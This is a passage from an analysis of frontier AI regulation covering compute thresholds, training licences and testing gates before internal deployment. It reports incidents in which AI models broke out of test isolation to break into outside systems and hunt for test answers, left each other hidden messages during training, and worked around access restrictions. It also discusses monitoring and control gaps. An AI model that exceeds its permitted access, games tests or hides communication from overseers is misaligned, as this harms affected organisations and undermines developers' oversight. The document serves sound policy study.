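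Drug companies can likewise look for new compounds and test them in the laboratory without approval for each one. Before a company first gives an experimental drug to people in the United States, it must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to stop the trial. The company needs separate approval to sell the drug. For AI, the equivalent of first giving a drug to people is again the first real use of a model, which may happen inside the company.

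The United States strengthened its drug laws after disasters. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that nobody had tested for toxicity, and it killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a drug. Congress strengthened the law in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Mark and Scher fear that governments may not be able to learn from a disaster in this way if it involves an AI system that surpasses human intelligence.

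Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a drug maker's later actions don't usually make a drug more dangerous once it has shipped, but an AI company's can make its service more dangerous. They think banking is a better comparison, because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, and financial rules often apply to the whole company.

Nuclear power is the best precedent for a training licence. Developers of nuclear plants have needed a permit to build as well as a licence to operate. Early approval lets regulators correct a bad design or location before the company pours the concrete. Danger during construction is not the main reason for the permit, since a reactor without fuel can't melt down. A bad model is easier to put right because the developer can delete or retrain it, although it may lose a lot of money. Officials can also learn much less about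 a model's abilities from a training plan than engineers can learn about a reactor from its plans.

The reactor's safety features are a more useful precedent. Mark and Scher compare them to keeping a model off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying its weights out of the data centre. A developer would need these protections in place early in the run, much like the security conditions in the worked example.

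If a model could do serious harm during training, for example by copying itself to outside computers, nuclear power would be a much closer comparison, because training would be more like running a reactor than building one. For models that developers can contain, aircraft and drugs seem to be better comparisons. They support not requiring a permit for most training, but they also suggest that waiting until public release to require approval is too late.

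### Amodei's case for aviation-style testing

On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of these risks worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

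Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous but not exactly how, so laws written then could easily have missed the most important risks. Under the company's own safety policy, he says, a fixed list of requirements could lead staff to spend 95 percent of their compliance effort on things that turned out to matter very little. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices. Amodei thinks the danger is now clear enough for binding rules, because Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models can do in cybersecurity.

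He doesn't argue that a training permit would be wrong in principle. If the most powerful systems come to look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", he expects that governments may need tougher measures, but he doesn't want them adopted before the evidence supports them.

Amodei's own account of how slowly governments work weakens his argument for waiting. He writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to pass a law. If so, a government that waits for clear evidence before it starts work on stronger rules may finish too late. He answers that governments should lay the foundations now so that they can respond faster next time, but those foundations would not yet give them the power to act. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it would have to apply for any training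 licence.

Other proposals from the same summer also leave the start of training alone. OpenAI had published its plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan, unlike the government in Anthropic's, could not block deployment. The FRONTIER Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in July, defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, according to the text in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). But Sexton reports that the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to restrict a model still in development, so a company could start a training run without permission and later have to stop it.

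Politics also helps explain why so many proposals look alike. CSIS found that by June 2026 the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while more modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law.

A longer policy framework that Anthropic (2026) released with Amodei's essay would require developers to have a security programme that protected their training systems as well as finished weights. But it would not require a permit or advance notice for a training run, or limit the run's size.

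It also requires no approval before internal use. Developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models they offered to customers and any substantially riskier ones they used internally. A company could therefore use a new model for its own research as soon as the model was finished, and the public might not learn of the risks until months later.

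## Deciding which models are covered

A rule that makes developers stop for tests or permission must define which models it covers. If it covers too many, officials will spend their time on models that can't do much harm, but if it covers too few, a dangerous model can reach the public without being tested or approved. Lawmakers have tried deciding coverage by measuring the model, the company that built it, or both.

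### What a law could measure

Training compute is the most common criterion for deciding which models are covered because developers can estimate it in advance, though it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

Tested capability is much closer to what a government cares about. For example, a law could cover any model that solves a certain share of hacking problems. But then someone would have to test the model to find out whether the law requires a test. A short screening test would reduce the work, though it could miss abilities that take longer to bring out.

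Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold exempts universities and small startups. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a startup with rich investors could train a very capable model while earning nothing. A threshold based on research spending would cover that startup. It would also include spending on the experiments and unreleased models that took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. However, officials would have to decide which salaries and servers count as AI spending, which is hard in a company with many other businesses.

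A law could also cover any model that matches the best existing one, a threshold that rises automatically as the technology improves. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a rival builds a better one. A developer also may not know how good its rivals' unreleased models are.

### Thresholds in laws and bills

The EU's AI Act combines several of these measures. Its strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below this threshold after considering factors like its test results and number of business users.

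American laws set the compute threshold ten times higher and often add a financial test. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The draft Great American AI Act uses the same revenue threshold, according to the official *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

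The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has the same compute threshold as California but two financial tiers. A developer falls into a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test for that tier, which cover the previous 36 months. A startup that had spent $12 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would be in neither tier. Only developers in the higher tier have to undergo assessment by an independent verification organization, a private assessor that the government licenses.

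| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Financial test for heavier duties | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | European Commission, up or down |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | State legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Commerce Department, but only upward |

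*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act in November, so the July figures may change.

### How a compute threshold ages

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimate that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. If that rate continues, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability after t years is:

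C(t) = C(0) / 6^t

The table is for a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today. It assumes the H100 chips from the earlier example, running at half their peak speed and rented for $2 per chip-hour.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 56 million | $112 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 9.4 million | $19 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 million | $3 million |

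After about 15 months, the compute needed for the same capability would also fall below the EU's threshold. The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. The compute needed after two years would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with a threefold improvement each year, and 10^24 FLOP with a tenfold improvement.

The calculation probably overstates how easily a small developer could catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, one technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient but a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. A developer with a small budget would then get less than the full sixfold gain.

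Whether lawmakers should respond by lowering the threshold depends on its purpose. To catch every model that could help with a biological weapon, they have to lower it as efficiency improves. To cover only the leading few models, they may have to raise it, because cheaper chips and bigger budgets will push a growing number of ordinary models past 10^26.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act allows only the second response. Under it, the Commerce Department must set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But the department may only raise the thresholds, and its review every two years considers only whether to raise them. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of 36 between reviews. Congress would have to pass another law to lower the thresholds.

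California is not much more flexible. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but amendments replaced this power with an annual report of recommendations to the legislature, according to a California Assembly analysis.

### Frontier models below the threshold

The problem had already occurred by December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic that the operation total includes post-training.

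Under a definition like California's, those models are not frontier models, however capable they are. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, even one model above the threshold. But some duties apply model by model. The safety framework in the July FRONTIER Act, for instance, must apply to "each frontier model" of the developer, so a company could leave out a very capable model if its training was efficient enough to stay below the threshold.

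Even if Kaplan's statement is true, some leading models could be above the line. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could have taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Most of the models could also be above the EU's lower threshold, since Kaplan gave only a ceiling, not a figure for each one.

The disclosure also casts doubt on outsiders' ability to check training compute. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but revised the figure sharply downward after reading Anthropic's statement. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. An inspector with access to the company's records could measure compute much more accurately, but a law that relied on public information would have misclassified some models.

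### Faster progress in pretraining

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published data suggesting that the sixfold estimate might itself be out of date. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a way to compare models from different developers and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity comes from the pretraining loss, L:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

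perplexity = e^L

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and each p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the right token a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent.

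This change doesn't translate directly into a new efficiency rate. The analysis compares loss with each model's release date, not with the compute used to train it, so larger training runs could explain part of the fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), also on LessWrong, offers a fairly ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges widely, from four to ten times, and Radar Digital reports that measures of capability did not speed up as much. But if efficiency is improving much faster than sixfold a year, a fixed threshold will become outdated even sooner than the table suggests.

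Perplexity could itself serve as a threshold and, unlike compute, would reflect better algorithms. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare companies. Perplexity also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability tests. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

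### Distillation and computation during use

A count of training operations at least includes reinforcement learning, if the law is well written. It can still miss much of the work behind a capable model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters learns from 2 trillion tokens written by a teacher with 300 billion:

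Training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Writing the tokens: 2 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The second line uses 2 instead of 6 because the teacher is run but not trained. Together the two steps take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the EU threshold. The student will usually be weaker than its teacher, but it may keep the one skill that worries a regulator. The definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run and later changes to the same model, but they don't clearly count the training of a separate teacher.

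The training compute total also excludes computation during use. A developer or customer can let a model reason for longer, or have it make a thousand attempts at a problem and keep the best. This can let the model solve problems it used to fail without changing its weights or adding to its training compute. Lowering the threshold would not account for these gains, so evaluators have to test the model with about as much computation as a determined user could afford.

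### When a modified model counts as new

Developers and their customers constantly change models, so a law also needs to say when a change is big enough to require a new evaluation. When another company modifies a model, the European Commission's guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

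Very few modifications are that large. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.005 percent of the original total. Such fine-tuning could remove the model's safeguards or make it much better at one dangerous task. The one-third rule protects small businesses from heavy paperwork, but it is a poor test of whether a modification has made a model more dangerous.

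The test in American texts depends more on the effect of the change. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model. The July FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a new feature.

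This is a better idea but a vague one, because a developer has to judge the risk to know whether it must assess the risk. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria, and each large developer must also explain how it decides. The criteria would need to deal with small updates that add up. If a developer improves a model by 2 percent every week, no single update looks significant, but after a year the model is 2.8 times as good by the same measure. Officials could catch this by comparing each version with the last one that evaluators tested.

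The FRONTIER Act is less clear about a startup that downloads a large model's weights and fine-tunes them. The Act's computing total includes the original training run and any later work "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that the startup inherits the whole total and becomes a frontier developer after brief fine-tuning, or that only its own computing counts, which would leave it far below the threshold.

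### Why errors matter more for a training licence

A bad threshold is a bigger problem for a training licence than for a release gate. Suppose developers build 100 models in a year, 10 of which could do serious harm, and a compute threshold covers 20 models, including 6 of the dangerous ones.

Under a training licence, the developers of 14 harmless models have to wait for permission, and 4 dangerous runs go ahead without official review. A release gate starts with the same 20 models, but testing can clear the 14 harmless ones. The law could also require a short screening test for the other 80 models, which officials can't run before training. If that test flagged 3 of the 4 dangerous models among them, evaluators would fully examine 9 of the 10 dangerous models.

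A licensing agency could also consider the developer's spending and past models, or call in an unusual run below the threshold, as *Certified Safe* proposes, but officials would first have to know about the run. A gate also gives officials more chances to correct a mistake, because they can later test and restrict a model they missed, unless the developer has already published the weights.

The gate's advantage over the licence depends on the extra tests of models that are not above 10^26 FLOP. If a law requires evaluation only for models above that threshold, the gate will miss the same four dangerous models as the licence.

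### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for compute is that a law needs a starting point and the alternatives are worse. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists the criteria that California's Department of Technology must consider when it reviews the state's definitions. Developers should be able to tell before training or deployment whether the law covers them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Capability tests fail the first criterion and often the second. Revenue does well on all of them but has little to do with the model. Compute does fairly well, although Anthropic's disclosure shows that verification needs access to company records.

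A first filter can also be crude if crossing it places little burden on developers. A government could require notice of every model above 10^25 FLOP, give each a short test and reserve the full evaluation for those that do well. A harmless model would be delayed by a few days. This lower threshold would restore some of the coverage lost to efficiency gains, though the government would have to keep lowering it too.

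A second option is to cover companies instead of individual models. Once a developer has trained one model above the threshold, or spends enough on AI research, the law could cover all its most capable models, however little compute they took. This would deal with the efficient Claude models directly. The compute filter would still be useful for finding new developers, and officials would need the power to bring a small model under the law if it did unexpectedly well in tests.

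California's legislature expected its definitions to need revision. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. In November 2026 the state government went further and recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Even with such standards, someone would have to choose which models to test most thoroughly. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure, as the deadline for the Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions.

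## The gate before internal use

Even a law that covers the right models can require testing too late, because a developer's staff may have relied on a model for months before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) names three dangers that don't depend on release: people inside the company could misuse the model, the model could act against its developer's wishes, and someone could steal its weights.

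Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model often has fewer restrictions inside the company than outside. Customers usually get a version that refuses harmful requests and has limited permissions. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version, which tries to comply with any request, and may let it read private code, change experimental programs and start training runs.

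This kind of use is already routine. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, for coding, generating data and other work. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a METR chart to compare the best Claude models available to Anthropic's staff with the best available to the public. On average, staff had the more capable model between late February and late September 2026.

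### What models did before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got around the restriction and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on July 21, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion. A week later OpenAI added that the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

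The warning signs began much earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents meant to work separately found a way to leave each other messages during a training run on May 12. One team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security incident in early July didn't know about it. OpenAI uncovered the full activity only after an alert on July 19, 68 days after the first message. Its monitoring software covered most of the coding that agents did for staff but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

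OpenAI then locked away the prototype's weights and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm.

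A release gate would never have applied to the prototype. A gate before internal use might not have prevented the break-in either, because the break-in happened during the kind of testing that such a gate would require. A government that requires tests before internal use therefore needs rules for those tests, including how the developer isolates the model and who monitors it.

Governments have the same problem with their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer provides internet access by default in these tests.

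Developers can also take months to discover an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after a setup error left the models connected to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, having missed it in a first search of about 141,000 records. A later search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

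In October the company reported milder cases, some from everyday internal use. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal and says the company briefed the White House and notified each agency. The company was judging its own model, but it had little to gain from publicising the cases.

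The most capable models may now stay inside companies for longer. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how common this view is. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

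If the companies did keep these models for internal use, a release gate would not cover the models that most worried their staff. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise warns against delaying a model's release unless its developer also delays development and internal use. A strict release gate with no check before internal use could make matters worse, because the company would still have the model but outsiders would have less chance to discover its faults.

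### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules from 2025. The four included the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which had not become law.

| Law or bill | Treatment of internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life | Where exempt research ends. Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
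| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks cover internal risks, and the state receives confidential summaries | How much internal use counts as "extensive", and how officials can check the summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California, plus registration of developers | The same questions, and which models a registered developer uses internally |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers provide code, data and weights on request | The ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody |

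All four have unclear boundaries. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but counts a company's "own use" as putting a system into service. An AI system that runs experiments for its developer could fit either description. The code of practice also lets companies decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, so a developer could treat its own offices as a low-risk setting and take few further precautions.

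The rules also rely on assessments at particular moments, while internal models change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it every day and connects it to new tools, so that small changes add up before the next report is due. The EU code calls for reassessment when a developer has reason to think its earlier safety case no longer holds, but the developer makes that judgement.

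Finally, regulators know very little about internal models. Users and researchers soon discover what a released model can do, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. Officials may have the power to demand information, but they first need to know there is something to ask about. This is a smaller problem for the leading American developers, since officials already know who they are. If a law gave them the power, officials could ask each developer for a list of its internal models, though they would still have to trust the list.

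Kwon and Casper studied legal texts in January 2026, when California's law was only a few months old and New York's weeks old. Their analysis shows what a company could avoid, but not whether any company had done so.

### What California requires

SB 53 deals with internal use more directly than most laws. According to the text on AGORA, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

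The developer must then send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks. Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly, but the law also lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public, and amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

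A developer still needs no outside test or permission before its staff start using a new model. It must publish a report by the time it deploys the model, but the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the report isn't due before internal use.

The law's duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. An intrusion like the one in July might count only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. That clause requires a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour in tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applied.

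Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sees a bigger weakness in enforcement. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but officials who see only a summary will struggle to recognise them.

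A Carnegie Endowment review led by Scott Singer is more optimistic than ARI about SB 53's design, though both see checking as unfinished work. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a critical first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. Yet a year after it passed, California still had basic choices to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The review also concludes that the state must get enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which would be a form of internal use.

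### Ways to close the gaps

Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without choosing between them. A law could avoid the argument over research and deployment by tying a company's duties to what its model does. Those duties could begin when the company relies on the model for important work, connects it to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. Such a rule targets the right thing, but officials would depend on the company to report when it does these things.

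A limit on the total computation spent running a model would be easier to check. Take the model with 300 billion parameters from the earlier examples, which uses about 2 × 3 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^11 operations for each token. Suppose a law allowed 10^23 operations before the developer had to treat the model as deployed:

10^23 / (6 × 10^11) ≈ 167 billion tokens

If a long task takes a million tokens, the developer could run about 167,000 of them. That is enough for extensive testing, but also for a lot of useful research. A lower limit would prevent more of the research, but it could also stop evaluators from finding out what the model can do when it reasons at length.

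Other remedies deal with what happens after internal use has begun. A regulator could require a new assessment when a model shows a certain ability or is given a risky new use, though developers might then train models to do well on the assessment. It could require companies to record every change and open the records to inspectors, which would catch gradual changes but require inspectors who understand the records. Developers could submit their underlying test data as well as summaries. Governments could also reward companies that disclose more than they must, for example with legal protection or faster procedures, but the companies taking the greatest risks would be the least likely to volunteer. All of these remedies need penalties for violations, and someone has to notice a violation before it can be penalized, so Kwon and Casper consider protection for whistleblowers essential.

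### A fixed wait, step by step

A simpler idea is to make every new model wait. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a personal proposal on LessWrong, describes how this could work:

1. Lawmakers set a minimum wait of X calendar days. It would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because some problems of more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear when many agents work together.
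2. The developer checks whether the rule covers its model. The rule covers a whole model family once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. Models below a minimum level of capability are exempt, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty.
3. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the weights.
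4. For X days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
5. After that, employees can use it for other work.

The hash lets the developer keep its weights secret, because nobody can work out the weights from it. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so if an auditor later inspects the model employees are using, a matching hash proves it is the one the developer registered.

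The coverage rule compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed the wait, so a developer couldn't avoid the wait through a series of small updates.

In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. For example, the developer might have just trained a corrected model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage. The body that sets the rules would then confirm or cancel the permission within a fixed number of days. These limits would make the exception hard to use for ordinary research, but cancelling the permission would not undo anything the model had already done.

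Training could continue during the wait. annawang considered blocking the next checkpoint as well, but that would give developers a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing. It could also create an overhang, in which better methods accumulate during the delay and cause a jump in capability when training resumes. Both are good reasons for not doing so, but the trouble at OpenAI began in a training run, which the rule would have allowed to continue. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt thousands of tasks with real tools, so training can be as risky as use.

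The core rule sets only a minimum time and doesn't require a model to pass its tests. To keep a dangerous model out of use, lawmakers would have to give someone the power to block it.

### Where testing ends and use begins

The proposal depends on a clear line between testing and use, which Kwon and Casper doubt anyone can draw. An engineer might test a new model by asking it to fix a fault in the company's training software. If the engineer then keeps the corrected software, the company has also used the model. A developer could describe months of research with the model as an evaluation of its research skills.

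One possible answer is a rule that nothing the model produces during the wait, apart from the safety findings themselves, can go into the company's software, training data or research. Inspectors could check the company's records of software changes for violations. They would not catch an engineer who remembers a clever idea from a test result, but the rule would stop a company from handing most of its coding to an untested model.

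Some safety work would still be hard to classify. Developers may want a new model to help find weaknesses in its own safeguards, or to monitor other models. A strict reading of "safety testing" would rule out monitoring, even if the new model were the company's best tool for it. But a broad reading would allow almost any project the company described as safety work.

### Frequent checkpoints and short tests

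The wait does not reduce the number of new models that staff eventually receive. If a developer registers a checkpoint every Monday and X is 14, employees can start using a new one every Monday too, but each is two weeks old. The load on testers grows with the wait:

checkpoints in testing at once ≈ X / days between checkpoints

With weekly checkpoints, a 14-day wait means two checkpoints are in testing at a time, and a 90-day wait means about 13. Few evaluation teams could examine 13 versions of a frontier model thoroughly. As annawang mentions, they could study one and assume that the rest are similar, but then someone has to decide how similar the versions must be.

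Ten days is also short for a full evaluation. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most systemic risks and methods, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks actively testing it. A ten-day wait would suit a first check for obvious dangers, and would still be much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic took before letting staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely.

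More time helps only if someone is monitoring the model. OpenAI took 68 days to uncover what its agents had been doing, although one team had seen signs of it within about two weeks. A 60-day wait without good monitoring could have ended before the company understood the problem.

### Secrecy

A registered hash is useful only if the developer registers every model. A company could cheat by leaving a checkpoint off the list, and the auditor would have no hash to compare it with. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) describes a similar problem with released models, where outsiders can't confirm that the system they are using is the one an inspector tested. Many software makers already publish hashes so that others can check for such a mismatch. An internal model is harder to check, because only someone with access to the company's computers can see what is running on them.

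Companies have good reasons to limit that access. An unreleased model may be their most valuable secret, and every inspector is another person who could leak it. Kwon and Casper point to banks, nuclear plants and drug companies, which already share sensitive information with regulators under confidentiality rules. Inspectors work permanently at American nuclear plants. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring AI companies to have embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. They would be well placed to notice a model missing from the auditor's list.

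Brinton proposes to avoid much of the secrecy by allowing companies to use only publicly released models for their own research. The public could then see roughly how capable those models were. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would give a company a strong reason to release a risky model sooner. It would also make the release gate much more powerful, because a model that officials blocked from release would be barred from research too.

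### The cost to research

A waiting period slows a developer less than it might seem to, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. If companies waited 60 days before using each new model for AI research, superintelligence would arrive about four months later. With a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, the delay would be 37 days. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. Some supporters of the wait want this delay, though most companies would consider it a drawback.

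Other drawbacks are easier to foresee. Engineers might spend weeks using a model with a known fault while its replacement waited. A developer whose foreign rivals faced no such rule would lose a little time with every model. If the wait rose to 90 days and each new model was much better than the last, the loss could be large.

### Is this a training licence by another name?

Critics could object that a gate before internal use would control training indirectly. Developers use their best models to write training software and generate data, so a company that couldn't use its newest model would train the next one more slowly. As AI does more of the research, the effects of restricting internal use will become more like those of licensing training runs.

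A gate before internal use still differs from a training licence in important ways. Under annawang's proposal, a developer can start any training run without asking anyone, continue it during the wait before internal use, and use older models to help. Officials would also have a model to examine, whereas for a training licence they would have only a forecast. Even if lawmakers let an auditor refuse internal use, the developer could retrain the model and try again.

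If the law treated reinforcement learning as internal use, the distinction would disappear, and the developer would have to stop partway through a run and wait before continuing. Lawmakers may be tempted to write the rule that way after the events at OpenAI, but they could instead require isolation and monitoring whenever a model uses tools, including in training. OpenAI imposed similar conditions on itself.

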